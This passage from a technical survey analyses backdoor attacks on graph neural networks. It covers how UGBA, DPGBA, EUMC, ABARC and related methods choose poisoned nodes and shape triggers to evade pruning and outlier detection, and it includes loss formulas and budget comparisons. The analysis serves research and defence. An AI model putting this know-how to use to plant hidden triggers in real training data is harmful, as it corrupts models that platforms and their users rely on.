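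Each generator update holds the surrogate's weights fixed. This approximation avoids a much longer computation, and the next five surrogate steps partly make up for it. Training is fast, taking 41.8 seconds on OGB-arxiv compared with 37.7 for GTA, and the time per round grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

The formal problem requires every trigger link to have a similarity of at least $T$, but the training objective is weaker and only penalizes links that fall short. Some triggers may therefore still fall below the pruning threshold.

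### Results with 10 to 160 poisoned nodes

The attack success rates below are averages over GCN, GraphSAGE and the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Each trigger had at most three nodes.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | $T$ | Pruning threshold, about | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 96.95% | 98.89% | 95.30% |
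| Pubmed | 40 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 92.27% | 92.87% | 93.06% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 97.43% | 90.34% | 96.81% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 96.59% | 93.07% | 90.95% |

The Pubmed figure without a defence looks like an error, because the separate results for the three architectures average 97.4%. GTA is also higher in those results, at 92.2% instead of the 86.64% in the main results, so the gap between the two attacks hardly changes.

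Pruning reduces UGBA's attack success very little on any dataset. On OGB-arxiv the drop is small but appears with all three architectures, as one would expect when $T$ equals the defender's threshold and some triggers fall just short of it. The drop on Flickr comes entirely from GAT, where success under Prune averaged 72.2% and varied widely between runs.

UGBA also did well against two GNN designs meant to resist attack. One of them, GNNGuard, gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes, but UGBA still succeeded 96.88% of the time on OGB-arxiv and 99.91% on Flickr. This result is not fully independent of the pruning result, because both defenses rely on similarity between linked nodes, which UGBA's generator learned to produce.

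UGBA's saving in poisoned nodes is clearest on OGB-arxiv. With GraphSAGE as the victim model, it reached 91.0% with 160 poisoned nodes. In the earlier budget test on the same architecture, GTA reached 82.7% with 800 and 94.8% with 2,400, so it would need between five and fifteen times as many nodes to match UGBA.

On the smaller graphs, the averages hide a more mixed picture. This table gives success rates without a defence, with GTA's first in each pair:

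| Dataset | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 98.9% / 98.8% | 99.5% / 92.7% | 72.3% / 99.3% |
| Pubmed | 92.8% / 96.3% | 92.7% / 96.0% | 91.2% / 100% |
| Flickr | 99.9% / 96.9% | 99.7% / 98.9% | 66.2% / 96.5% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.2% / 98.8% | 55.5% / 91.0% | 94.3% / 100% |

On Cora and Flickr, GTA did at least as well as UGBA against GCN and GraphSAGE, even though it chose its nodes at random. UGBA's higher averages on these datasets come from GAT, where GTA's results were erratic. When no defense was used, attacks on these graphs evidently had more poisoned nodes than they needed. Flickr may differ from OGB-arxiv because its genuine features predict its classes so poorly (accuracy is about 46%) that a model quickly learns any reliable signal, including a trigger. The share of false labels doesn't explain the difference, since it was roughly 1% on both datasets.

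On OGB-arxiv, the largest graph, clean accuracy fell from 65.50% to 64.10% under UGBA but stayed at 65.54% under GTA. A platform would probably not notice a drop of 1.4 points, but the drop is odd because UGBA's selection rule includes a term to prevent it. False labels on typical nodes may do more harm than the same number on random nodes. The drop would also be consistent with a program that actually picked the highest-scoring nodes, and therefore nodes with many links.

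Dai and colleagues also varied the number of nodes per trigger on OGB-arxiv:

| Trigger size | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Success reportedly rises with trigger size, but it levels off at two nodes and dips at five. An attacker could therefore use two-node triggers and create 320 fake accounts for training instead of 480, with almost no loss of success. The best size differs between attacks. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) found that success on Cora rose until triggers had five nodes, while increasing the stock of triggers from 20 to 100 made almost no difference. The stock consists of condensed triggers, so its size can't be compared directly with UGBA's ten poisoned nodes.

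### Which part saves budget and which evades pruning

UGBA differs from GTA in more than one way, so comparing them can't show what each part of UGBA contributes. Dai and colleagues therefore tested three reduced versions of UGBA on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv: one with randomly chosen nodes, one without the similarity loss ($\beta = 0$), and one with both changes.

Selecting poisoned nodes at random lowered the attack success rate with and without a defence, and made results vary much more between runs. Removing the similarity loss had the largest effect under Prune+LD, where both versions without it did far worse than full UGBA. Node selection therefore makes a given budget more effective, and the similarity loss helps the triggers survive pruning.

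The experiment measured success at a fixed budget, so it doesn't show how many more randomly chosen nodes would be needed to match the selected ones. In a separate test with 80 to 480 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, UGBA's lead over the older attacks was largest at the smallest budgets. Dai and colleagues attribute this to node selection, but the older attacks also used different triggers, and any lead will shrink as every attack approaches 100% success.

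Their discussion of these tests also doesn't cover whether the similarity loss weakens UGBA when nobody prunes, which matters for the conflict between success and concealment. The comparison with GTA offers only a hint. Against an undefended GCN, UGBA was three points behind GTA on Flickr, level on Cora and well ahead on OGB-arxiv, so any harm from the similarity loss was small enough for other improvements to hide it.

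### Central, typical or borderline nodes

GBAST places its triggers at nodes with a high degree and a high closeness centrality, meaning that few steps separate them from the rest of the graph. UGBA's degree penalty steers it away from such nodes. On Pubmed with a GCN as the victim, UGBA succeeded 96.3% of the time and GBAST 55.1%. Under the Prune+LD defence, the rates fell to 92.3% and 21.3%. Dai and colleagues take the result without a defence as evidence that choosing nodes by clustering works better than choosing them by centrality, but most of the gap probably comes from GBAST's handmade trigger, since GTA came close to UGBA with random nodes.

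Later attacks often prefer borderline nodes, which are hard for a clean model to classify. *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) hides its trigger in the text attached to nodes. It trains a surrogate GNN and poisons nodes the surrogate is uncertain about, with a minimum coverage of classes so that the falsely labeled nodes don't all come from the same class. The paper argues that nodes near a decision boundary are easier to redirect.

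*Krait* (2024) attacks graph prompt tuning, in which a small learned prompt adapts a pretrained graph model to a new task. It preferentially poisons nodes with low homophily, whose neighbours tend to be unlike them, and can narrow the selection to those with few links. Like UGBA, it selects the nodes before the model is trained.

The arguments for poisoning typical nodes and for poisoning borderline nodes seem to contradict each other. One way to compare them is by how well a node's own features explain its training label. Suppose a clean model gives a typical "genuine" account a 1% chance of being malicious and a borderline account a 40% chance. If the attacker labels both as malicious, the cross-entropy loss is −ln(0.01) = 4.6 for the typical account and −ln(0.4) = 0.9 for the borderline one. The typical account's features fit the malicious label poorly, so training pushes the model more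 strongly to rely on the trigger. The borderline account is easier to move to the malicious class, but partly because the model can do this without learning the trigger at all.

By this reasoning, a model should learn a trigger better from typical nodes when the labels are false. Typical nodes should also reduce clean accuracy more, because the same large loss distorts the weights for genuine features. An auditor would find their labels more suspicious too, since a false label on a borderline account could pass for an honest mistake. When labels stay correct, uncertain members of the target class should work better, because their features explain their labels least well. Zhang and colleagues choose such nodes for this reason in their 2026 clean-label attack.

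Testing this argument would take an experiment that keeps the trigger, graph and budget the same and changes only the selection rule. UGBA's ablation comes closest, but it compares clustering only with random selection. If UGBA did use the highest scores, it may already have been selecting untypical nodes.

*A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) uses a more direct rule to choose which nodes to poison. The trigger is a combination of feature entries, such as three particular words in a paper, and the attacker changes only labels in the training graph. Papers outside the target class that already contain those words weaken the attack, because the model learns from them that the words don't indicate the target class. The attacker therefore adds up each such node's values for the chosen features and relabels the nodes with the highest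 sums as the target class. Each change removes a counterexample and adds a supporting example.

### Choosing again after each round of training

All of these rules pick the poisoned nodes once, before the attacker has seen how well they work. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, revise the choice repeatedly. They attack graph classification, where the budget is the share of training graphs that can be poisoned, and note that five earlier attacks on this task chose their graphs at random. Their triggers modify existing links or mask features instead of adding a subgraph.

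The method depends on forgetting events, in which the model assigns a poisoned graph to the target class after one pass through the training data but not after the next. On PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, 38.2% of the samples had at least one such event. Earlier work on images had suggested that samples with repeated forgetting events contribute more to a backdoor than those the model learns at once and retains. This fits the argument about typical nodes, because a sample is hard to retain when its genuine features contradict its label.

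The attacker starts with a random set of poisoned graphs and trains a surrogate model while counting the forgetting events. The attacker then discards a fraction $\alpha$ of the set, namely the graphs with the fewest events, and replaces them with random graphs from the rest of the pool. An older version for images kept $\alpha$ fixed. Wang and colleagues adjust it according to how much the success rate changed since the previous round:

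- After a clear rise, $\alpha$ goes down in proportion to the rise, so that the attacker keeps more of a good set.
- After a small change in either direction, $\alpha$ goes up in proportion to the size of the change.
- After a clear fall, the attacker returns to the previous set.

For example, suppose the set has 100 graphs, $\alpha$ is 0.3, and the adjustment rate is 1. If the success rate rises from 60% to 70%, $\alpha$ drops to 0.2, and the attacker replaces 20 graphs in the next round instead of 30. At the end, the attacker uses whichever set had the highest success rate.

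The rule for small changes is flawed because it increases $\alpha$ by an amount that depends on the size of the change in success rate. The rule is meant to make the search more aggressive when progress stalls, but if the success rate doesn't change at all, $\alpha$ stays the same.

Wang and colleagues report that the method needs fewer poisoned graphs for a given success rate, but the attacker has to train a surrogate in every round, whereas UGBA selects with one trained GCN. The search also scores each set by its effect on the surrogate, so the chosen graphs could suit that model better than the victim's. To test this, Wang and colleagues attacked one victim with the same architecture as the surrogate (GCN) and one with a different architecture. *Boosting Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* applies a similar idea to correctly labelled graphs, picking those with low model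 confidence or frequent forgetting events.

### One trigger node and no poisoned nodes

An attacker who can read a trained model's weights may not need to poison anything. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, design a single new node without changing the training data or the weights. The model should put any node the attacker links to this one in the target class. Their budget is the number of features the new node has. Each feature is either present or absent, like a word in a paper.

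The fastest of their methods ignores the GCN's non-linear step. Without that step, the weight matrices of all the layers multiply into one, which gives a single number for how strongly each feature supports each class. For the target class $t$, the attacker computes

$$\delta_t = \sum_{c} (w_c - w_t)$$

where $w_c$ lists the support that every feature gives to class $c$. Suppose the word "insulin" has a support of 3 for the target class and of 1 and 0 for the two other classes. Its entry in $\delta_t$ is (3 − 3) + (1 − 3) + (0 − 3) = −5. The attacker gives the new node the features with the most negative entries, up to the budget. The target node doesn't appear in the formula, so the same features serve for every target, and the calculation takes about a thousandth of a second.

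On Pubmed, one feature gave a success rate of 73% to 89%, depending on the target class, and ten features gave 98% to 100%. On Cora, 50 features gave 65% to 97%, and 200 gave 94% to 100%. Chen and colleagues found that the attack worked on most nodes once the trigger node had about as many features as an average node, so it doesn't need an unusual number of them. They also limited the attack to features that occur alongside the target's own features somewhere in the original graph, and the success rate didn't fall significantly. This restriction checks for odd combinations of features, whereas pruning checks how similar linked nodes are.

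This is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because the attacker plants nothing in the model and only exploits associations it learned from clean data. The attacker doesn't need to poison any training data but does need access to the model's weights. When Chen and colleagues designed the trigger node on a surrogate model without this access, success on the social network BlogCatalog with 400 features fell from 95–99% to 61–89%. Predictions for nodes with many links were also harder to change, because the trigger is only one of many neighbours.

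Dai and colleagues' comparison of UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA gives some idea of what poisoning adds for an attacker without such access. TDGIA and AGIA also leave the training data alone and only inject nodes at test time. Against a pruned GCN on OGB-arxiv, both succeeded about 66% of the time, while UGBA, with 160 poisoned nodes, succeeded 94% of the time. On Flickr, the success rate was 77% without poisoning and 99.9% with 80 poisoned nodes.

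## Why did similar-looking triggers still stand out, and what does it cost to hide them?

Cosine similarity ignores the length of feature vectors, so UGBA's generator can enlarge a trigger's features without making the trigger any easier to prune. For example, a trigger node with features (10, 0) has a similarity of 10 / (1 × 10) = 1 to a node with features (1, 0). But if most feature values in the graph lie between 0 and 2, the trigger is an outlier, and a defender who also checks the size of the features will find it.

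Zhang and Dai checked this on Pubmed by compressing the features of clean nodes and triggers to two dimensions and plotting them. The triggers from both GTA and UGBA lay far from the clean data. Zhang and Dai then asked whether a defender could remove these triggers with outlier detection (OD), which financial companies already use to find unusual transactions.

### Outlier detection with DOMINANT

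Their detector was DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder from 2019. An autoencoder compresses each input into a short description, then tries to rebuild the input from it. Because the description is short, the autoencoder learns the most common patterns, so it rebuilds typical nodes well and unusual ones badly. In the example above, it might rebuild (1, 0) as (1.1, 0), an error of 0.1, and (10, 0) as (2, 0), an error of 8. DOMINANT scores each node by combining the error in its features with the error in its links.

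The defence works as follows:

1. The defender trains DOMINANT on the poisoned graph, triggers included.
2. The defender removes the 3% of nodes with the largest errors and notes the cut-off.
3. The defender trains the GNN on the remaining graph.
4. At test time, the defender scores incoming nodes with the same detector and removes any above the cut-off.

With 40 poisoned nodes and a GCN as the victim, OD lowered GTA's attack success rate on Pubmed from 86.6% to 0% and UGBA's from 92.3% to 0%. The 40 triggers contain at most 120 nodes, but OD removed about 480, or 3% of the training graph, so most of the removed nodes were genuine. Even so, OD changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on unpoisoned versions of all four benchmark graphs, whereas pruning had lowered it by 3.3 points on OGB-arxiv.

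A success rate of exactly zero is lower than removing the triggers should produce. Without its trigger, a target node should get its normal prediction, which on Pubmed is the target class about a third of the time. This is probably why GTA still had a 28.10% success rate on that dataset after pruning. Zhang and Dai may have counted every trigger they removed as a failed attack. OD clearly worked, but its zeros don't show that it worked better than pruning.

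### Why generators drift towards outliers

Zhang and Dai argue that training leads GTA and UGBA to produce outliers, though neither was designed to, because a victim model learns to associate an unusual trigger with the target class more easily than an ordinary one. The generator is trained to fool the surrogate, so without constraints it produces unusual triggers. UGBA's similarity loss only partly prevents this, since the generator can still make the features larger.

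A model with a single weight $w$ shows the effect. It scores a node by $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is the trigger's feature value. For one poisoned node, a training step raises $w$ by $c \cdot x$, where $c$ depends on the learning rate and the size of the model's error. The score of a test node with the same trigger then rises by $c \cdot x^2$, which is $c$ when $x$ is 1 and $100c$ when $x$ is 10. An attacker who keeps to the ordinary value of 1 would need 100 poisoned nodes to match the effect of a single outlier in one step.

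The ratio would be far smaller in practice, because training takes many steps and the error shrinks as the model learns. Ordinary values have a further disadvantage because genuine nodes have them too, mostly with other labels, and each of those nodes pulls the weight back. A trigger that looks ordinary therefore gives the model a weaker signal, and the simplest way to compensate is to repeat the trigger on more nodes, which uses more of the attack budget.

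The results for SBA fit this explanation but don't prove it. SBA-Gen's trigger features imitate those of real nodes, and OD hardly affected it on Pubmed (32.0% without the defence and 31.7% with it). But the attack had little success for OD to reduce, since 32% is about what random guessing would achieve. SBA's triggers are also handmade, which could instead explain why they are weak. A better test is to force a learned trigger to look ordinary.

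### How DPGBA hides its triggers

Zhang and Dai did this in their distribution-preserving graph backdoor attack (DPGBA). It aims for in-distribution triggers, whose features fall within the range and pattern of clean nodes. It keeps a trigger generator like UGBA's and adds a second network, the detector, which tries to tell triggers from genuine nodes while the generator tries to fool it. The two networks compete over

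$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T_P} \log\left(1 - f_d(g)\right)$$

where $f_d$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that its input is genuine, $V_s$ is a set of genuine nodes and $T_P$ is the set of triggers. The detector's training raises this sum and the generator's training lowers it. If the detector gives a trigger a 10% chance of being genuine, that trigger contributes log(0.9) = −0.11. If the generator adjusts the trigger until the detector can only guess, the contribution falls to log(0.5) = −0.69. The detector gets 20 updates for each update of the generator, so the generator always faces a well-trained opponent.

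The choice of $V_s$ matters because real graphs contain outliers of their own. On a social network, a news agency's account might post 500 links a day. If the detector learned to accept that account as genuine, the generator could copy it and produce triggers that another outlier detector would still reject. DPGBA therefore trains the detector only on typical nodes. The attacker runs DOMINANT on the clean graph and keeps the nodes whose reconstruction error is less than

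$$\mu + \gamma\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the mean error and $\delta$ the standard deviation. Zhang and Dai set $\gamma$ to 1 on Cora and to 0.01 on the three larger graphs. The smaller value excludes almost every node that is harder than average to rebuild.

With only these additions, DPGBA succeeded less often than GTA and UGBA. Zhang and Dai therefore added a loss that strengthens the trigger's effect on the node it attaches to. In slightly simplified form, it is

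$$\mathcal{L}_E = -\sum_{i,j} S(z_i, z_j)\ -\ \sum_{i,t} \log \frac{S(z_i, z_t)}{S(z_i, z_t) + \sum_k S(z_i, z_k)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the surrogate's representations of two nodes with triggers, $z_t$ is its representation of a genuine member of the target class, $z_k$ ranges over its representations of genuine nodes from other classes, and $S$ is cosine similarity.

The first sum favors triggers that give different nodes similar representations in the model. Ann and Dev may have little in common, so if their representations are nearly the same once the triggers are attached, the triggers must be contributing most of what the two share. The target label is then associated with one consistent pattern, even though each trigger's own features are ordinary.

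The second sum draws that common representation towards the target class. Suppose Ann, with her trigger attached, has a similarity of 0.8 to a malicious account and similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 to two genuine ones. The loss is −log(0.8 / 1.2) = 0.41. If a better trigger changes the similarities to 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, the loss drops to 0.15. Cosine similarity can also be negative, so the logarithm may be undefined. Anyone who reimplements the loss should probably exponentiate the similarities first, as is usual in losses of this type.

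DPGBA also puts more weight on nodes that are hard to attack when it trains the generator. It multiplies each node's term in the attack loss by $\exp(-p)$, where $p$ is the surrogate's predicted probability of the target class after the trigger is attached. A node with $p = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.41 and a node with $p = 0.1$ gets 0.90, so the harder node counts about twice as much.

The generator minimises

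$$\mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

where $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the weighted attack loss, $\alpha$ sets the weight of concealment and $\beta$ the weight of the strengthening loss. DPGBA chooses its poisoned nodes at random, without UGBA's clustering.

### Results with and without outlier detection

The table gives attack success rates averaged over GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT, with triggers of at most three nodes. OD reduced the success rates of both GTA and UGBA to 0% on every dataset.

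| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA, no defence | UGBA, no defence | DPGBA, no defence | DPGBA, OD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 91.6% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 88.1% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Flickr | 160 | 88.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 92.5% | 98.2% | 95.1% | 92.4% |

DPGBA lost between one and three points to OD. Clean accuracy stayed within half a point of the accuracy on an unpoisoned graph.

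The test favours the attacker in one respect, because DPGBA uses DOMINANT to choose the nodes that train its detector and is then tested against DOMINANT as the defence. Zhang and Dai also tested DPGBA against five other outlier detectors, with a GCN as the victim, and the attack success rate fell by at most 3.4 points, on Cora. Four of the five are also autoencoders, so the results are stronger evidence that the triggers evade detectors similar to DOMINANT than that they evade outlier detection in general. The fifth, GAAN, trains a generator and a detector against each other, much as DPGBA does, and it lowered the success rate by no more than one point on any dataset.

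### What concealment costs

To separate the effects of the losses, Zhang and Dai tested DPGBA on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv without the detector, without the strengthening loss, and without either. Both versions without the detector worked well against undefended models, but OD removed almost all of their triggers. Removing only the strengthening loss made the attack less effective than full DPGBA, both with and without OD. Every version kept the extra weight on hard targets, so the experiment doesn't show how much that contributes.

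Varying the two weights on Flickr gave more direct evidence of a conflict. With no defence in place, the success rate fell as $\alpha$ rose, so training the generator to make more ordinary-looking triggers also made them weaker. Raising $\beta$ increased the success rate again. To get past OD, Zhang and Dai recommend an $\alpha$ of at least 1 and a $\beta$ of about the same size.

So hiding the trigger does weaken it, as the shortcut explanation predicts. It is less clear whether the attacker needs more poisoned nodes to compensate. Zhang and Dai varied the budget on Flickr from 40 to 200 nodes and found that DPGBA performed about as well as UGBA without a defence, even though UGBA chooses its nodes more carefully. On that graph, the strengthening loss apparently made up for the weaker signal. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA was three points behind UGBA at the same budget, but random node selection could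 explain that gap as easily as the hidden triggers. No experiment measured how many extra nodes DPGBA would need without the strengthening loss.

DPGBA takes longer to train than UGBA, at 60.6 seconds against 41.8 on OGB-arxiv. That is still fast, but its strengthening loss compares every pair of unlabelled nodes, so the computation grows with the square of their number. Zhang and Dai limited this on the larger graphs by sampling 4,096 nodes in each round. The loss also makes the trigger dominate its node's representation, so the prediction changes sharply when a defender cuts the link between them. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* later used this change to detect DPGBA.

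### An ordinary node in the wrong place

A trigger has to be ordinary for the graph and also suit the node it attaches to, so passing OD doesn't guarantee that it will survive pruning. Ann's features are (2, 4, 4) and her friend Ben's are (1, 4, 8). A fake account with features (8, 4, 1) has the same length as Ben's, 9, and nothing about it is extreme. But its similarity to Ann is only 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 would remove the link. The account with features (18, 36, 36) matches Ann's proportions perfectly, so it would survive pruning, but it is far too active to pass OD.

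DPGBA's detector checks only whether a trigger looks genuine, so Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity loss when they tested the attack against Prune. With a GCN as the victim, this version succeeded 88.6% to 94.7% of the time, which was half a percentage point to five points lower than UGBA, depending on the dataset.

It is uncertain whether the same version also evades OD. The OD results reported with the pruning test are identical, to the last decimal, to those for DPGBA without the similarity loss, in both success rate and clean accuracy on all four datasets, so they were probably carried over from the earlier experiment. If so, Zhang and Dai showed that one set of triggers can evade OD and another can evade pruning, but not that one set can do both.

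*Attack by Yourself* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPGBA against both defences, apparently without the added loss. The attacker in this paper wants to have a node classified as any class, using a different trigger for each, so the success rates are averages over all target classes. Each cell of the table gives the rates with no defence, with Prune and with OD.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA | EUMC |
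|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 | 87.7 / 15.2 / 65.0% | 83.1 / 84.8 / 86.6% | 87.3 / 84.3 / 87.9% | 97.4 / 93.5 / 96.8% |
| Pubmed | 150 | 86.9 / 33.4 / 88.6% | 88.9 / 92.6 / 89.7% | 91.5 / 89.5 / 89.5% | 96.4 / 95.0 / 96.2% |
| Flickr | 300 | 93.1 / 15.0 / 26.4% | 24.6 / 24.4 / 18.1% | 53.5 / 68.6 / 79.7% | 90.4 / 90.3 / 89.6% |
| OGB-arxiv | 800 | 68.4 / 3.1 / 28.2% | 63.7 / 69.3 / 62.6% | 68.8 / 13.0 / 54.1% | 83.8 / 84.1 / 83.4% |

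On OGB-arxiv, pruning cut DPGBA from 68.8% to 13.0% but did not weaken UGBA. On Cora and Pubmed, DPGBA remained effective after pruning. The pruning thresholds probably explain the difference between datasets, since pruning removed links with a similarity below 0.1 on the two smaller graphs and below 0.8 on OGB-arxiv. An ordinary trigger can easily exceed the lower threshold without being designed to match its neighbour.

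The OD figures are harder to reconcile with Zhang and Dai's zeros. Both papers used DOMINANT, yet in Li and colleagues' tests GTA and UGBA kept nearly 90% on Pubmed, and DPGBA lost more to OD than UGBA did on OGB-arxiv. The larger budget may be part of the reason. With 100 triggers of five nodes each, almost a fifth of the nodes in Cora's training graph belong to triggers. The autoencoder trains on so many of them that it may learn to reconstruct them. And if the defender still removed only 3% of nodes, or about 80, even a perfect detector would leave more than four fifths of the trigger nodes in place. A large budget could therefore hide outliers from this defence, although it would expose the attacker to a label audit.

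That can't be the full explanation, because on OGB-arxiv a 3% quota would just cover all 4,000 trigger nodes, and UGBA still lost only one point. Training triggers for 40 classes at once may also produce less extreme features than training for a single class. Until someone runs both set-ups with the same code, the claim that OD eliminates UGBA's triggers is supported only for small budgets and a single target class.

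### Triggers taken from the graph itself

Li and colleagues also proposed the effective and unnoticeable multi-category attack (EUMC), shown in the last column of the table. They developed it because generators perform poorly with several target classes. On Flickr, UGBA's success rate fell from 99.7% with one target class to 65.5% with three and 24.7% with all seven.

Instead of inventing a trigger and then teaching it to look genuine, EUMC starts from genuine pieces of the graph:

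1. The attacker picks random unlabelled nodes and copies a small subgraph around each.
2. The attacker attaches each copy to a set of typical nodes, chosen by UGBA's clustering, and uses a GCN trained on clean data to measure how much the average probability of each class changes.
3. If a copy raises some class by more than 0.2, it becomes a candidate trigger for that class. For example, a group of accounts that raises the average probability of "malicious" from 10% to 35% would qualify. The attacker keeps the 40 strongest candidates for each class.
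4. For each node to be attacked, the attacker selects the candidate whose features are most similar to the node's. The attacker links the node to the closest member of the subgraph and to any others above a similarity threshold.
5. The attacker then optimises the candidates against a surrogate, with a similarity loss like UGBA's on the links that join trigger and node.

EUMC avoids the weak signal of an ordinary trigger differently from DPGBA. The subgraphs in its pool already push a clean model towards the target class, so the poisoned labels only have to strengthen an association that the model would learn anyway. An experiment on Flickr supports this reading. Without a defence, full EUMC succeeded 89.4% of the time. The rate fell to 61.5% when Li and colleagues started from random features instead of real ones, and to 67.4% when they assigned each subgraph to a random class. Starting from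 random links lowered it only to 82.0%. Results for the weaker versions had standard deviations of up to 37 points, so the exact sizes of these gaps mean little.

Linking more trigger nodes to the target gives the trigger more influence but makes it harder to conceal, because some links will join dissimilar nodes. Linking every trigger node gave 79.7% without a defence and linking only the most similar one gave 75.3%, both below the threshold rule's result.

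EUMC lost at most four points to either defence on the four graphs in the table. Li and colleagues attribute this to taking the triggers from the original graph, which they say preserves its feature distribution. But step 5 then changes the copied features, and the only limit on the changes is cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. The OD results suggest that the triggers stay ordinary in practice, but GTA and UGBA also did well against the same detector on Pubmed, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

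EUMC poisons many nodes in total but relatively few per class. The attacker assigns each poisoned node a random target class, so 100 nodes on Cora give about 14 for each of its seven classes, and 800 nodes on OGB-arxiv give 20 for each of its 40. Zhang and Dai used 565 nodes for a single class on OGB-arxiv. Spreading the false labels over all classes also keeps any class from growing suspiciously large. On Cora, however, the 100 false labels make up between 15% and 20% of all labels, so an auditor who rechecked a few dozen labels would almost certainly find some false ones.

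### Constraints on relations and values

Some attacks try to define more precisely what makes a node look genuine. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Relational Constraint Modeling* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks concentrate on features and neglect the relationships between nodes, which makes their triggers easier to detect. Its attack, RCCBA, uses a conditional generative adversarial network. As in DPGBA, a generator and a detector compete, but the generator also receives information about what to imitate. Constraints on relationships keep the trigger close to the original graph. To choose the poisoned nodes, the attacker combines several GNN architectures and looks for nodes that have little effect on their neighbours. UGBA's penalty on well-connected nodes has a similar aim.

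Yang and colleagues report an average success rate above 90% with less than 0.1% of the data poisoned, and say that the attack evades both pruning and outlier detection. If the percentage refers to all nodes in the graph, 0.1% of OGB-arxiv is 169 nodes, about as many as UGBA's 160 and less than a third of DPGBA's 565. On Pubmed it would be about 20 nodes, half the number each earlier attack used. This would be evidence against the idea that hidden triggers need larger budgets. However, the average could hide a poor result on one dataset, and the claim, like DPGBA's, would need to be confirmed by testing one set of triggers against both defences.

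*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* sets limits on the individual values. Its attack, ABARC, adds no nodes. In graph classification, the attacker picks a random 20% of the nodes in each graph and changes their features under three constraints:

- The changed graph must keep a minimum cosine similarity to the original.
- Every new value must lie within the range found in the graph.
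- Every new value must be of the right type, so an atomic number has to be an integer.

In one of the paper's worked examples, the attacker selects two atoms in a ten-atom molecule and starts from the graph's average atomic number, 1.7. No atom can have that value, so the attacker searches upwards for one that satisfies the constraints and chooses 6, which is below the molecule's maximum of 10. After the attacker changes the other features in the same way, the similarity to the original is 0.7033, just above the threshold of 0.7.

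In node classification, the attacker changes the node's own features and deletes its links to dissimilar neighbours, whose influence would otherwise dilute the trigger. In the social-network example, this would mean editing Ann's account. A fraudster could do that to their own account, but not to a business rival's.

ABARC succeeded at least 95.85% of the time on Cora, CiteSeer (another citation network) and Flickr, and clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Its success rate also stayed above 99% against a defence that repeatedly deletes random links and 40% of a node's features, then takes a majority vote. UGBA's success rate fell to between 73% and 85% under the same defence. Part of the reason must be that the defence can delete the links that attach UGBA's triggers, whereas ABARC's trigger is in the node itself.

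The attack needs no fake accounts, but its budget allows far more poisoned nodes than UGBA's. The attacker can access and alter 5% of the dataset, which is about 135 nodes on Cora and 4,460 on Flickr, while Dai and colleagues allowed UGBA 10 on Cora and 80 on Flickr. For graph classification, the attacker alters only 1% of the graphs, which is 11 to 20 in each of the three datasets.

The paper didn't test ABARC against Prune or OD. Feature values can each be in range but form an absurd combination. In Cora, each node is a paper, and each of its roughly 1,400 features records whether it contains a certain word. ABARC's default setting changes 30% of a node's features to the same value, which could mean marking some 430 words as present. Each entry would be valid, but the combination would stand out strongly to an autoencoder. It would also violate the similarity limit of 0.5 unless the node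 already had more than 100 of the words, so the experiments must have treated the features in some way that the description leaves out.

ABARC provides further evidence that concealment weakens a trigger, at least in graph classification. When the attacker raised the similarity threshold there from 0.3 to 0.99, the success rate fell noticeably and the loss of clean accuracy grew. In node classification, changing the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 made almost no difference. The paper suggests that altering some of a node's many features hardly affects its overall similarity. If so, the threshold didn't restrict the attacker much.

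*Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* acknowledges that many of ABARC's molecules are chemically invalid because the altered atoms have the wrong number of bonds. A defender who knew the chemistry could filter these molecules out before training. The paper also acknowledges that its triggers cannot reach a high success rate if they have to obey bonding rules.

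## What does an attack lose by leaving labels correct or links unchanged?

Most attacks leave two traces even when the trigger looks like an ordinary neighbour. The poisoned node has a false label, which an auditor can recheck, and a new link to the trigger, which a defender can cut. Four attacks from 2025 and 2026 avoid at least one of these traces. CGBA and DPSBA leave every label correct. CGBA, SPEAR and TAGBD add no links, because they put the trigger in the node's own features or text.

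### Why a correct label weakens the trigger

The comparison of typical and borderline nodes suggested that a model relies most on a trigger when the node's own features contradict its label. When the label is correct, the model can already predict it from the features, so the trigger is nearly redundant.

With cross-entropy loss, the first training step changes the trigger's weight in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label when the trigger is absent. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the target class is "malicious".

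| Poisoned account | Label | p | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical genuine account | Malicious (false) | 0.01 | 0.99 |
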